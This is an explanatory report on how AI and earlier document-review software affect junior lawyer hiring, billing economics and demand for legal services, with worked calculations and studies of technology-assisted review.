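# Automation of routine legal work: effects on entry-level lawyer jobs and the demand for legal services

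## What junior lawyers do and how their work is paid for

Routine legal work follows a repeatable pattern, such as reviewing documents, searching past court decisions, filling in standard contracts and writing first drafts. Law firms have long given much of this work to new lawyers, who learn by doing it while the firm charges clients for their time. Software now does a growing share of these tasks. If clients need fewer hours from new lawyers, firms have less reason to hire them. But legal help may also become cheaper, and people and companies may then buy more of it. That would replace some of the lost work, though possibly with work for more experienced lawyers.

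### Two matters and the people who work on them

Suppose a manufacturer sues a supplier over faulty parts. In a US lawsuit, each side must hand over the relevant documents it holds, which may include years of email. Someone has to read them and mark each one as relevant or not, confidential, or privileged (an exchange between client and lawyer that the other side has no right to see). Someone else searches for earlier court decisions on similar contracts, summarises them in a memo, and writes the first draft of a motion asking the judge to rule on a point. A senior lawyer then rewrites the draft, decides which arguments to make, and appears in court.

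If the same manufacturer wants to buy a smaller company, its lawyers first carry out due diligence, a check of what the buyer is getting. They read the target's leases, loans and customer contracts, looking for terms such as a customer's right to cancel if the company changes hands. They also prepare standard documents, such as confidentiality agreements, board resolutions and employment contracts, mostly from the firm's templates. The senior lawyer negotiates who bears the loss if a hidden debt turns up later.

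In *From up or out to up and out*, an April 2026 essay from Harvard Law School's Center on the Legal Profession, Anthea Roberts and David Wilkins class contract review, due diligence and first-pass research as rule-based, high-volume work, and distinguish it from judgment, which takes years of practice. The distinction is less clear in daily work, where even a reviewer doing very repetitive work must use judgment to decide whether an email to a company lawyer asks for legal or business advice.

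Several kinds of worker share the work on these two matters. Partners, who are owners or senior lawyers of the firm, bring in clients and supervise. Associates are salaried lawyers who are not owners, and they do most of the research, first drafts and due diligence. A "junior" associate is one in roughly the first three years. Paralegals, who are not licensed lawyers, organise the evidence and prepare standard papers under a lawyer's supervision. For a large document review, the firm often brings in contract lawyers because they cost much less than associates. It usually hires them through a staffing agency, and only for that matter.

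The manufacturer also has in-house lawyers, who choose the outside firm, keep some work for themselves and check the bills. Few beginners start there. According to NALP, the US association that collects data on legal hiring, most in-house lawyers join after several years in private practice.

Counts of lawyers depend on how their jobs are labelled. The instructions for PwC's *2026 Billing Rate & Associate Salary Survey (BRASS)* (2026) reserve "associate" for lawyers on the track to partnership. They class lawyers off that track, who tend to do more routine work for less pay, as "staff attorneys", and put lawyers who specialise in handling electronic evidence in a separate category. Nearly three quarters of the largest and most profitable US firms took part in the previous year's survey.

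### Language models and invented citations

The current wave of automation uses language models, AI systems that are trained on text and can read, answer questions and draft in ordinary language. They build their output piece by piece, each time adding a likely continuation of the text so far. This is enough to draft briefs, analyse contracts and compile case law, the uses listed in Thomson Reuters' *2026 Report on the State of the US Legal Market*, but a characteristic error is to cite a court decision that does not exist, complete with party names, a court and a page number. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they filed a brief with decisions invented by ChatGPT and then stood by them. Connecting a model to a database of real cases lowers the risk, but the lawyer who signs a filing is still responsible for every citation in it, and checking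 them takes up part of the time saved on drafting.

### The billable hour

Most law firms charge by the billable hour, which is an hour of a lawyer's work billed to a client at a set rate. Lawyers log their time in short units, often of six minutes, with a note of the task. The firm multiplies the hours by each person's rate, and a partner reviews the draft bill before the firm sends it. According to Thomson Reuters' spending data, 90% of legal spending is still billed at standard hourly rates. The alternatives include fixed fees, where the client pays an agreed sum however long the work takes.

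Lawyers' hourly rates vary widely. At the 100 highest-grossing US firms, known as the Am Law 100, the average lawyer's standard rate passed $1,000 in 2025, compared with about $600 at other firms, according to Thomson Reuters. Individual lawyers' rates are rarely public, but firms in bankruptcy cases must file their fees with the court. Davis Polk's filing for April 2026 listed a lawyer two years out of law school at $1,410 an hour and the lead partner at $2,935, according to Above the Law's *Two Years Out of Law School and Billing $1,410/Hr* (2026). Associates at firms ranked 151st to 200th by revenue averaged $390 an hour in early 2026, according to invoice data in ComplexDiscovery's *One benchmark, three directions* (2026).

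A standard rate is a list price, and firms rarely collect all of it. They lose some to discounts agreed in advance and some to write-offs, which are hours that the partner removes from the bill or the client refuses to pay for. PwC's instructions give the example of a lawyer whose standard rate averages $205 over a year. Discounts reduce this to $199, and writing off 100 hours reduces the amount billed to $188 per recorded hour. Actual discounts are larger. In Thomson Reuters' *Law firm rates in 2026* (2025), associates' agreed rates were 91.5% of standard rates, and firms collected 85.6% of the value of the work at those agreed rates. An associate with a $1,000 standard rate therefore brings in about $783 an hour.

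Write-offs reduce revenue from associates' work more than from partners' work, so multiplying junior lawyers' hours by their list rates greatly overestimates what a firm earns from them.

### What one associate earns for the partners

On June 2, 2026, the New York firm Milbank raised its salary scale to $235,000 for first-year associates and $455,000 for the most senior (Bloomberg Law, *Milbank, McDermott Raise Associate Salaries Up to $455,000*, 2026). By November, the recruiter Larson Maddox (2026) described that scale as the benchmark for large firms, although some had delayed their raises until early 2027. The scale is not typical of the profession. According to NALP's *$225,000 Entry-Level Salaries Not Yet the Standard at Large Firms* (2025), the median first-year salary in January 2025 was $200,000 in a sample made up mostly of big firms, and $150,000 in firms of 250 lawyers or fewer.

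The table covers two invented first-year associates who each work 1,800 billable hours a year. That is close to the 2014 average of 1,806 reported in NALP's *Update on Associate Hours Worked* (2016). Associates worked 2,081 hours in total that year, so about one hour in eight was not billable. The $390 rate comes from invoices and already includes any discount. The $1,000 rate is a round guess for a top-paying firm. First-year rates were nearing that level at a handful of firms two years ago, according to Above the Law's *Want an Elite Senior Partner on Your Case* (2024). Other costs, such as bonus, benefits, office space, support staff and software, are together assumed to equal salary.

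| | Lower-ranked firm | Top-paying firm |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly rate | $390 | $1,000 |
| Value of 1,800 hours | $702,000 | $1,800,000 |
| After agreed discount (91.5%) | already in the rate | $1,647,000 |
| Collected (85.6%) | $601,000 | $1,410,000 |
| Salary | $150,000 | $235,000 |
| Other costs | $150,000 | $235,000 |
| Left for the partners | $301,000 | $940,000 |

Both results are probably too high for a new associate. The $390 is an average over associates of all ages, and firms are likely to write off more of a newcomer's time than a sixth-year's. The cost structure is more certain than these totals. Salary and office costs for the year don't depend on how much the associate bills, so the lower-ranked firm recovers them after about 900 hours, and nearly all revenue after that is margin. If the associate's paid hours fall by 10% and nothing else changes, the partners lose about $60,000,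 a fifth of their margin.

How automation affects a firm's revenue depends largely on which hours it replaces. Firms already write off about a seventh of the value of associates' work, and Thomson Reuters points out that AI can replace those unpaid hours first without reducing revenue. A firm can therefore use a good deal of software before its partners lose income.

### Leverage and the staffing pyramid

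A partner can work only a limited number of hours, but can also share in the margin on associates' hours. Leverage is the number of associates per partner. At the lower-ranked firm in the table, a partner with two such associates gains about $600,000 a year beyond what their own hours bring in. A third associate would add another $300,000, provided there is enough work to fill the time. Such a firm is shaped like a pyramid, with many juniors at the base and few owners at the top.

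Samuelson and Jaffe wrote in 1990 that law firms' profits had traditionally come from large numbers of associates who were paid a fraction of the revenue they generated (quoted in the study *Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz*). Associates accepted this because they had a good chance of becoming partners. But differences in leverage explained only 20.9% of the differences in profit per partner in that study's regression, which included the very profitable Wachtell firm.

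Analysts also measure leverage by hours worked instead of headcount. *Q2 2026 LFFI analysis* (Miranda, 2026) uses Thomson Reuters' index of law-firm finances to compare the hours of associates with those of equity partners, who own the firm. The ratio reached a record 1.55 at the end of 2025 and was 1.47 in the first half of 2026, a time of year when it usually dips. Associates as a group were therefore not losing work to partners using software. But the ratio combines the hours of all associates, from first-years to eighth-years, so it could rise even if beginners had less work.

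The pyramid keeps its shape only because people leave the firm. Under the rule lawyers call "up or out", an associate either makes partner after some years or goes elsewhere. In *Tournament of Lawyers*, Galanter and Palay describe the competition for promotion as the incentive that drives young lawyers at a large firm. The firm replaces those who leave with graduates or with lateral hires, who are experienced lawyers from other employers.

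Routine work also trains junior lawyers. In Axios' *AI threatens Big Law's talent pipeline*, the law professor Nik Guggenberger says that junior work has always served both billing and training, and that automation could leave juniors with nothing to practise on. An associate who reads two hundred leases for a buyer learns to recognise an unusual one. Firms also need juniors who can become partners, and in Bloomberg Law's *Latest Associate Pay Raises Reflect Start of ‘Prestige Law’ Era* (2026), the consultant Peter Zeughauser argues that someone has to hire first-years for that reason alone. But an individual firm can let its competitors train them and then hire them as third-years.

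### How graduates get in

In the United States, law is a three-year postgraduate degree, and large firms hire mainly through a summer job between the second and third years. These summer associates earned a median of $3,850 a week in 2025, according to NALP (2025). Firms use the summer to assess students for permanent posts. *Biglaw Summer Associate Recruiting Leaves OCI in the Dust* (Zaretsky, 2025) reported that 97% of the second-year students in the 2024 programmes received a permanent offer and that students accepted 90% of the offers. Few people get in later, as only 22% of the offices in a survey by NALP (2026) recruited final-year students in 2025, and those offices made 180 offers in total.

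Firms therefore make their main hiring decision before the summer job, and they have been making it earlier. NALP (2026) found that firms made 85% of their offers for the 2026 summer programmes before July 2025, when most candidates had finished only one year of law school. ABA Journal's *Didn't get a summer associate offer* describes a class that was recruited in 2024, worked the summer job in 2025 and graduated in 2026. The first-year associates who started in autumn 2026 thus reflect what firms expected in 2024. If a firm decided in 2026 that it needed fewer beginners, its summer programme would shrink in 2027 and its first-year class only in 2028.

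In England and Wales, future lawyers do paid training between study and qualification. A future solicitor at a large firm typically signs a training contract, often about two years before starting, then spends two years rotating through departments as a trainee before qualifying. The firm then decides whether to keep the new solicitor, so it can employ fewer junior lawyers either by offering fewer training contracts or by keeping fewer trainees when they qualify. Since 2021, candidates have also been able to qualify through two years of legal work, including paralegal work, at up to four organisations.

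Australian firms recruit students through clerkships late in their degrees and hire many of them into a yearly graduate programme. The graduates rotate through practice groups. Before or during the programme, they also complete a course of practical legal training, which they need to be admitted as lawyers. LawFuel's *From 40 Hours To 4* mentions the graduate cuts that MinterEllison, one of these firms, made in May 2026.

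### Three numbers that people confuse

Legal jobs, lawyer jobs and first jobs for law graduates are different quantities that are often confused. Legal jobs include paralegals, secretaries and a firm's accountants. Lawyer jobs include partners and lateral hires with twenty years of experience. First jobs for graduates are a small yearly flow into the profession, and they can fall while both of the larger totals rise. For example, Thomson Reuters found that the average large US firm increased its lawyer headcount by 2.9% in 2025, but that figure covers every level of seniority, so it doesn't show whether graduate hiring rose or fell.

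ComplexDiscovery points out that the AI-related job cuts at Clifford Chance, a large London-based firm, affected about 50 London posts in finance, human resources and information technology. None were associate posts, although Axios cited the cuts in an article on the threat to junior lawyers. Softer demand and a transfer of work to Poland and India also contributed to the cuts.

Mistakes about the number of junior lawyers usually appear in headline figures that don't specify which job titles they cover. Even a careful table can mislead when it compares countries. PwC tells firms to report UK trainees as law clerks, the same category as American students in summer jobs, so a count of associates in a London office excludes trainees.

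## From hours saved to jobs: the basic calculation

Junior lawyers keep their hours only if cheaper legal help brings in enough new matters to offset the time software saves on each one. Senior lawyers' work on each matter stays roughly the same, so any extra matters add to their hours. A short calculation shows how strongly clients would have to respond to lower prices for junior lawyers' total hours to stay the same.

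### The formula

The calculation uses four quantities:

- Hours saved, written *a*, is the share of junior hours on a matter that automation removes.
- Pass-through, written *φ*, is the share of the cost saving that reaches the client as a lower price.
- Price elasticity, written *ε*, is the percentage rise in the quantity bought when the price falls by one percent.
- The junior share, written *s*, is the part of the old bill that pays for junior hours.

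If juniors account for 40% of a bill and lose half their hours, the saving at the old hourly rates is half of 40%, or 20% of the bill. In general the saving is *a·s*. The client receives a share *φ* of it, so the new price as a fraction of the old one is

1 − *φ·a·s*

A one percent price cut raises the number of matters by about *ε* percent. A larger cut works like a series of one percent cuts, and their effects compound. The number of matters therefore changes by the factor

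(1 − *φ·a·s*)^(−*ε*)

Senior hours per matter stay the same, so total senior hours change by this factor too. Junior hours per matter fall to 1 − *a* of their old level, which gives total junior hours a factor of

(1 − *a*) × (1 − *φ·a·s*)^(−*ε*)

Junior hours always fall relative to senior hours in this calculation, because extra matters raise both by the same proportion. Even if clients bring in enough extra matters to restore the old number of junior hours, juniors do a smaller share of the work.

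### A worked example

Suppose a matter takes 60 junior hours at $400 an hour and 40 senior hours at $900. The juniors' part of the bill is $24,000 and the seniors' part is $36,000, for a total of $60,000. If software halves the junior hours and the firm passes the full saving on to the client, the bill falls by $12,000, or 20%, to $48,000.

A firm with 300 such matters a year needs 18,000 junior hours, or ten associates at 1,800 hours each. If *ε* is 1, the lower price brings in 75 more matters. Senior hours rise by 25%, from 12,000 to 15,000. Junior hours fall by 37.5% to 11,250, enough work for just over six associates. Clients still spend $18 million a year, but $2.7 million of it shifts from junior to senior hours.

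Total hours fall by 12.5% in this case. Each matter takes 70 hours instead of 100, so clients would have to bring 43% more matters to keep the total steady. For a 20% price cut to raise demand that much, *ε* must be about 1.6. To keep junior hours steady, clients would have to bring twice as many matters, which requires an *ε* of about 3.1. The general formula for the junior break-even point is ln(1 − *a*) ÷ ln(1 − *φ·a·s*), or ln 0.5 ÷ ln 0.8 here.

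In practice, a firm may keep half the saving, for instance by raising its rates, so that the client pays $54,000. Senior lawyers may also need time to check the software's output. Five extra senior hours would cost $4,500 and reduce the saving from $12,000 to $7,500. Software fees would also reduce it.

| | New bill | Senior hours if ε = 1 | Junior hours if ε = 1 | ε that keeps total hours steady | ε that keeps junior hours steady |
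|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full pass-through | $48,000 | +25% | −37.5% | 1.6 | 3.1 |
| Half pass-through | $54,000 | +11% | −44% | 3.4 | 6.6 |
| Full pass-through, 5 hours of checking | $52,500 | +29% | −43% | 2.2 | 5.2 |
| Half pass-through, 5 hours of checking | $56,250 | +20% | −47% | 4.5 | 10.7 |

Senior lawyers do the checking, so it can increase their hours even though it makes each matter more expensive. It reduces junior lawyers' hours, because the smaller price cut brings in fewer matters. If firms pass on half of their savings and check the work, clients would have to double their matters in response to a price cut of about 6%, which is hard to imagine in most kinds of legal work.

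All these results depend on the inputs. The value of *a* has to come from timed tests of real tasks, *φ* from what clients pay, and *ε* from what they buy after prices change.

### Displacement and the Jevons argument

Economists use the term "displacement" for the loss of junior hours on each matter. The extra matters are the demand effect, and people who expect it to be large often cite the Jevons paradox. In 1865, the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that using coal more efficiently would lead people to burn more of it. According to *William Stanley Jevons and The Coal Question* (2014), Jevons called the opposite view "wholly a confusion of ideas", because efficiency expanded the economy and so increased demand for coal. Keynes later found Jevons's wider argument about coal consumption exaggerated, but the point about efficiency is still influential.

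The paradox holds only if demand is elastic, meaning that buyers respond strongly to price. Policy Gradients' *The Bottom Rung* explains that coal use rose because demand for coal was elastic. In the simplest case, where fuel is the only cost, an engine that needs half the coal does the same work at half the price, and coal use rises if *ε* is above 1.

Keeping junior lawyers' hours steady takes a much stronger demand response, because their work is only part of the bill. In the example, halving their hours lowers the price by only 20%. The break-even elasticity is always at least 1 ÷ (*φ·s*), which is 2.5 when juniors account for 40% of the bill and clients receive the whole saving. If juniors instead accounted for 80% of the bill, halving their hours would lower the price by 40%, and an *ε* of about 1.4 would keep junior hours steady. The demand effect is therefore most likely to protect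 juniors in work such as large document reviews, and least likely where clients mainly pay for a partner's advice.

### More legal work does not mean more junior jobs

More legal work does not always mean more junior jobs, although people often assume it does. In the example with full pass-through, total hours rise and junior hours fall for any *ε* between 1.6 and 3.1. At an *ε* of 2, total hours rise by 9%, senior hours rise by 56%, and junior hours fall by 22%.

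Angelo (2026), in *A 160-year-old paradox explains why AI will create more lawyers and accountants*, reports that Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, thinks the Jevons paradox applies to law and accounting. Slok could be right about the number of lawyers even if firms hire far fewer graduates. Bloomberg Government's *AI Won’t Replace Junior Lawyers. It Will Give Them Better Work* (2026) goes further by predicting that AI will create more work for firms, including for their most junior lawyers. That prediction needs a separate argument about which lawyers will do the new work.

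Wolters Kluwer, a company that sells AI software to law firms, forecasts growing demand for legal services. In *The most reassuring argument about AI and jobs*, Lichtenberg (2026) points out that the profession can grow as forecast without hiring more beginners.

The mistake is easy to spot when the evidence is a total, such as a firm's revenue or billable hours. Shuchman notes in *Big Law May Be Training AI Better Than Its Associates* that revenue at the 200 highest-grossing US firms has risen steadily while entry-level hiring has stayed flat for four years. Software may not be the cause, but the example shows that revenue is a poor guide to junior hiring.

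The opposite mistake is to treat every hour saved as an hour of work lost for good. Economists call this the lump of labour fallacy, a term Lichtenberg traces to the economist David Schloss in 1891. In the calculation, this means setting *ε* to zero, so junior hours fall by the full 50% and senior hours don't change.

### Garicano's knowledge hierarchies

The calculation assumes that software takes over routine work but not senior work. The economist Luis Garicano's *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (2000) helps explain why senior time might stay valuable. In his account, workers learn to solve the most common problems and pass the harder ones to specialists, who can then spend their time on problems that others cannot solve. A law firm fits this description well, since associates write most of the first drafts and partners handle the questions that associates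 bring them.

Garicano's (2025) slides, *Discussion of AI in the Knowledge Economy*, give a simple version. Problems vary in difficulty from 0 to 1, and a worker with knowledge *z* can solve a share *z* of them. Each problem the worker passes up takes the expert a share *h* of the time the worker spends on a project. One expert can therefore support 1 ÷ (*h* × (1 − *z*)) workers, a number known in law firms as leverage. If associates can solve half of their problems, and each question takes a partner half as long as a project takes an associate, the partner can support four associates.

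Garicano and Hubbard (2016), in *The Returns to Knowledge Hierarchies*, used US census data on earnings and staffing at thousands of law offices to estimate that lawyers produce at least 30% more than they would if partners could not delegate work to associates. According to Garicano and Hubbard (2018), in *Earnings Inequality and Coordination Costs*, hiring a first associate extended a partner's skill by about 30% more in 1992 than in 1977, because coordination had become easier.

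AI could let a partner support more associates, or it could replace some of them. If software helps associates solve three quarters of their problems instead of half, the partner in the example can support eight associates. If the software does the associates' projects itself, the partner needs fewer associates.

*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) analyses both possibilities by adding AI to Garicano's model. When AI can only advise people, the least knowledgeable workers gain most, because they can solve harder problems without a human expert. When AI can also work alone, the most knowledgeable people gain most, because they can use it for routine work. The least knowledgeable lose if this AI knows only as much as a routine worker, but gain if it knows as much as an expert, because they can then get expert help cheaply.

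The basic calculation is closest to the case in which AI works alone but knows only as much as a routine worker. Even in that case, Ide and Talamàs's model doesn't predict how many junior posts would disappear, because everyone in it finds work and AI changes only what they do and earn. Garicano's slides add a case in which computing power is so plentiful that it is free. People who know less than the AI then drop out of the work altogether, which Garicano calls "entry displacement".

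Language models also weaken one advantage of a hierarchy. An associate who is stuck usually knows it and asks for help, so a partner can concentrate on the exceptions. A model often gives no sign that it has made an error, so someone has to check its ordinary output as well. Xu, Hou and colleagues (2025) modelled this problem in *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* and found that successful adoption depends mainly on keeping the rate of such errors low. The worked example allows five hours for this checking, and a firm with less reliable software would need more.

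### Whether software removes the easy or the hard part of a job

Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, argue that automation's effect on an occupation depends on whether it removes the easy or the hard tasks. They compare two kinds of clerk whose routine tasks computers took over. Accounting clerks lost simple bookkeeping but still solved problems in the accounts. Inventory clerks lost some of their more skilled tasks, such as computing prices, but still counted and stocked goods.

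Between 1980 and 2018, the number of accounting and bookkeeping clerks in the United States fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, while their average hourly pay, adjusted for inflation, rose from $13.07 to $18.17. The number of stock and inventory clerks rose from 538,000 to 1.48 million, and their pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43. Autor and Thompson found the same pattern across 303 occupations. Removing easy tasks tended to raise pay and reduce employment, because fewer people could do the work that remained. Removing hard tasks tended to lower pay, because more people could do the job. Thompson gave MIT Sloan the example of taxi drivers. When satellite navigation made knowledge of local streets less valuable, many more people became drivers and wages fell.

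Reviewing documents and writing first drafts are mostly the easy part of an associate's job. If software does them, the remaining work needs more judgment than most first-years have, so firms may hire fewer juniors and pay them more. The same software could have the opposite effect on paralegals. Spotting unusual contract terms may be one of the hardest parts of a paralegal's job, and if software found them, someone with less training could do the job. The licence requirement limits this kind of entry among lawyers.

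Applying this to law is an extrapolation. Autor and Thompson studied whole occupations up to 2018, before language models were in common use, and census data do not distinguish first-year associates from partners. They also assume that demand for each occupation's output is elastic (*ε* above 1). They acknowledge that accounting clerks may instead have lost jobs because the clerks became more productive and employers did not need more of their work.

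Junior pay could help distinguish these explanations. It should tend to fall if firms simply need fewer hours of junior work, and rise if the remaining work requires more skill. Milbank's salary increase in June 2026 fits the second explanation better, but it could also result from a few very profitable firms competing for the same graduates.

### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation's most important omission is probably that juniors may use AI to do senior work. Wingens argues in the Bloomberg Government article that firms should train juniors to use AI so that they can take on higher-value work sooner. According to a 2022 survey of merger lawyers cited by Ide and Talamàs, automated document review had let juniors spend more time on legal analysis and clients.

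A small shift of this kind changes the result considerably. If juniors in the worked example also take over ten of the 40 senior hours and need the same time for them, a matter takes 40 junior hours and 30 senior hours, and its price falls to $43,000. With full pass-through and an *ε* of 1, junior hours fall by only 7% and senior hours rise by about 5%. Junior hours hold steady if *ε* is about 1.2, compared with 3.1 without the shift. This shift is therefore a better argument than the Jevons paradox for expecting AI to be good for junior lawyers, though it depends on whether partners and clients will trust a second-year lawyer with the work.

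The calculation also leaves out new kinds of task. Research by Autor and three co-authors, summarised in MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?*, found that new work counteracts job losses from automation and creates demand for scarce expertise. That demand may favour experienced lawyers over beginners, but juniors could do some of the new tasks. If juniors did the five hours of checking in the example, at $400 an hour, their total hours would fall by 30% instead of 43%.

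The calculation also assumes that the client gets the same product as before. According to Lichtenberg, Wolters Kluwer predicts that AI will lead clients to expect more of lawyers' work. Juniors might then spend some of the saved time on more thorough research, which would make *a* smaller than a timed test suggests. Better work could also attract clients even if the price stayed the same, while poorer work could drive them away or lead to expensive corrections later.

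Finally, firms with market power may not lower their prices at all. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (Zhang, Esposito and Yang, 2026) models a premium law firm that competes with a cheaper one. In the model, AI improves the cheaper firm's service, and the clients who care most about price move some of their work there. The clients who remain are less sensitive to price, so the premium firm can charge more even as it loses work.

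In the model's simplest case, the most profitable markup over cost is 1 divided by the average price sensitivity of the firm's work. Suppose each extra dollar on the hourly rate drives away 0.3% of the price-sensitive work and 0.1% of the rest. If the firm has equal amounts of both, the average is 0.2% and the best markup is $500 an hour. If price-sensitive work shrinks to a quarter of the total, the average falls to 0.15% and the best markup rises to $667. This assumes the premium firm doesn't change its own use of AI. If it adopts the software too, its lower costs may reduce its price.

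Data from a single firm can give a misleading value for *ε*. When a client moves a matter to a cheaper firm, that firm's low price appears to have created demand, but the total number of matters has not changed.

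## Document review: an earlier wave of automation and its results

Lawyers have used software to sort documents since the 1990s, so the calculation can be checked against what happened in document review. In tests, the best software removed almost all of the reading. The number of lawyers in the United States kept rising even after a newspaper reported in a 2011 headline that the software was replacing armies of lawyers.

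### Why email made review expensive

In 1978, five television studios involved in an antitrust case against the broadcaster CBS spent more than $2.2 million examining six million documents. This was about 37 cents a document, or roughly $1.25 at 2011 prices. John Markoff reported the case in a New York Times article, which the linguist Mark Liberman discussed in Language Log's *Legal automation* (2011).

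Email made collections of this size common. An email is stored in every recipient's mailbox, along with the replies and attachments, while a paper memo might exist in a few filed copies. In *Centre Cannot Hold*, Beisner quotes law professor Martin Redish's 2001 prediction that electronic discovery would bring burdens "of a completely different magnitude".

In *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe*, a sex discrimination suit against the advertising group Publicis and its public relations firm MSL, the federal magistrate judge Andrew Peck (2012) put the collection at about three million emails, although the first phase covered only 30 employees. Reading them all at 50 an hour would take 60,000 hours, a year's work for 33 associates. MSL expected to pay $5 for each document its lawyers reviewed, which would come to $15 million for the whole collection.

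### Recall, precision and the limits of keyword search

Lawyers first tried to reduce the number of documents they had to read by searching for keywords. Two measures of how well a search works are recall, the share of all relevant documents that it finds, and precision, the share of the documents it finds that are relevant.

Suppose a manufacturer suing over faulty parts has a million emails, of which 20,000 are relevant. A search returns 25,000 emails, including 16,000 of the relevant ones. Its recall, the share of relevant emails it found, is 80%, and its precision, the share of returned emails that are relevant, is 64%. The search missed 4,000 relevant emails, and someone must weed out 9,000 irrelevant ones. Accuracy is a poor measure here, because a reviewer who marked every email irrelevant would be right 98% of the time without finding any relevant emails.

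Blair and Maron (1985), in *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, tested keyword search on about 40,000 documents from a lawsuit over a transit accident. Two defence lawyers wrote 51 requests for information, and two experienced paralegals ran the searches, revising them until the lawyers believed they had at least 75% of the relevant documents. On average, 79% of the documents retrieved for a request were relevant (precision), but the searches found only 20% of the relevant documents (recall). The recall figure is an upper estimate because Blair and Maron looked for missed documents in only part of the collection.

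The lawyers overestimated recall because they saw only what the search had found, and most of that was relevant. The search missed documents that used other words. People who might have been to blame for the accident wrote of an "unfortunate situation" or a "difficulty". One technical system had five names, and the researchers gave up tracing them after a full working week.

Blair and Maron explained part of the problem with arithmetic. Suppose a searcher thinks of a certain word 60% of the time and 70% of relevant documents contain it. The chance that the search finds a given relevant document is 0.6 × 0.7, or 42%. Single words often return thousands of documents, so the searcher adds a second word to narrow the results. If the searcher thinks of that word half the time and 60% of relevant documents contain it, the chance falls to 0.42 × 0.5 × 0.6, or about 13%. The calculation assumes the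 words occur independently, which is too pessimistic for words that tend to appear together.

### Technology-assisted review step by step

In technology-assisted review, also called predictive coding, lawyers mark sample documents as relevant or not, and the software learns from these decisions to rank the remaining documents by likely relevance. Spam filters work in much the same way. With this method, lawyers don't have to guess which words to search for.

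Remus and Levy (2017), in *Can Robots Be Lawyers?*, describe the core of early versions of the software as a statistical model. Its outcome is 1 for a document the lawyers marked relevant and 0 for any other. Its inputs include the frequency of certain words and short phrases. The software finds the weights that best reproduce the lawyers' decisions, then applies them to documents nobody has read. An email about an "unfortunate situation" can therefore score highly if the rest of its wording resembles that of emails about the accident.

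The plan in the Publicis case is a good example because the court published it. MSL's lawyers began with a random sample of 2,399 emails to get a margin of error of two percentage points at 95% confidence. That margin requires 1.96² × 0.25 ÷ 0.02², or about 2,401 documents. Correcting for the size of the collection lowers this slightly to 2,399.

Senior lawyers then coded the sample, along with documents they had picked by judgment or found by keyword search. The plaintiffs' keywords alone added 4,000 documents. Junior associates, staff attorneys and paralegals did none of this coding.

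The next step was to train the software. It scored the emails from 100 (most likely relevant) to 0, and in each of seven rounds the lawyers were to check at least 500 more emails and correct its errors. If the results were still unstable after the seventh round, Peck was prepared to order more rounds.

The parties disagreed about how many documents to review. MSL proposed to review and hand over only the 40,000 highest-scoring documents, at a cost of $200,000. Peck refused to set a cutoff in advance, because nobody yet knew how many important documents would fall below it.

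In the last step, validation, MSL's lawyers would read another 2,399 emails, drawn at random from those the software had rejected, to see whether it had missed anything important. The plaintiffs complained that the plan set no limit on how many relevant emails this sample could contain. Peck answered that their content mattered more than their number, because a single crucial email might be reason to retrain the software while several repetitive ones might not.

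Validation samples are easy to misread because a few relevant emails in the sample can mean that the search missed thousands. In the example with a million emails, the search leaves 975,000 behind, of which 4,000 are relevant. A random sample of 2,400 of these would contain about ten relevant emails. That result is consistent with anything from about 1,900 to 7,500 missed emails, and so with a recall between 68% and 89%.

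The Publicis plan required lawyers to read at least 12,000 documents, about 0.4% of the collection, to train and check the software before they reviewed the documents to be handed over. It also gave senior lawyers work that the most junior staff would have done in a manual review. This may not have lasted, as Remus and Levy heard that firms were already passing the training work to more junior lawyers.

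### How human reviewers compared

Many lawyers considered human review of every document the gold standard. The best-known challenge to this view was Grossman and Cormack's *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient* (2011). It used a 2009 exercise in which research teams searched 836,165 emails and attachments from Enron, the failed energy company, for documents that answered mock legal requests. Law students and professional reviewers separately read samples of about 7,000 documents per request, and a senior lawyer settled the matter when a team disputed a reviewer's decision. From the reviewers' results, Grossman and Cormack estimated how well people would have done if they had read the whole collection.

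| Subject of request | Recall, with software | Recall, manual | Precision, with software | Precision, manual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepaid commodity deals | 77.8% | 75.6% | 91.2% | 5.0% |
| Deals under one accounting rule | 67.3% | 79.9% | 88.4% | 26.7% |
| Financial forecasts | 86.5% | 25.2% | 69.2% | 12.5% |
| Destruction of documents | 76.2% | 36.9% | 84.4% | 25.5% |
| Football and gambling | 76.1% | 79.0% | 90.7% | 89.0% |
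| Average | 76.7% | 59.3% | 84.7% | 31.7% |

The software-assisted teams read 1.9% of the documents on average. Their advantage in precision was statistically significant, but their advantage in recall was not. The safest reading is that they found about as many relevant documents as manual reviewers would have, with far fewer false hits.

Manual review can have low precision even when reviewers are fairly careful. In the example with a million emails, a reviewer who wrongly marks 3% of the 980,000 irrelevant emails as relevant produces 29,400 false hits. Precision then can't exceed about 40%, even if the reviewer finds all 20,000 relevant emails.

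Grossman and Cormack examined 211 relevant documents that human reviewers had missed, and judged that 65% of the misses were plain mistakes and only 4% were open to argument. In one case, the request was about destroying documents, and a professional reviewer rejected an email whose author planned to spend the morning shredding.

The study shows what skilled teams could do, and an average product may do much worse. Grossman and Cormack chose two of the eleven teams because they expected those two to do well, and one of the two was from Cormack's university. Ten years later, Grossman and Cormack (2021) complained of "pseudo-science" in the promotion of products sold as technology-assisted review.

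The share of hours saved, *a*, also depends on the comparison, and measuring it against work that nobody would have paid for overstates the loss of jobs. Cormack's university team spent about 118 hours on four requests, or about 30 hours each. Even at 100 documents an hour, a person would need about 8,400 hours to read the collection once, which puts *a* above 99%. But few clients would pay for that much reading, and Peck considered it too expensive in the Publicis case. If lawyers would instead have read 50,000 keyword hits, cutting that number to the team's average of about 14,400 would save 71% of the reading.

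### Court approval and the cost of discovery in 2012

Lawyers hesitated to use predictive coding until a judge had accepted it. Judge Peck did so on February 24, 2012, in what appears to be the first US court decision to approve it. The plaintiffs had already agreed that the defendant, MSL, could use the software, so Peck only had to decide how. He thought that the rules for gathering evidence did not require perfection and that the method seemed better than keyword search or having people read every document. He stressed that it would not suit every case. A district judge upheld his orders that April, according to *District Court Judge Adopts Orders Approving Use of Predictive Coding* (2012).

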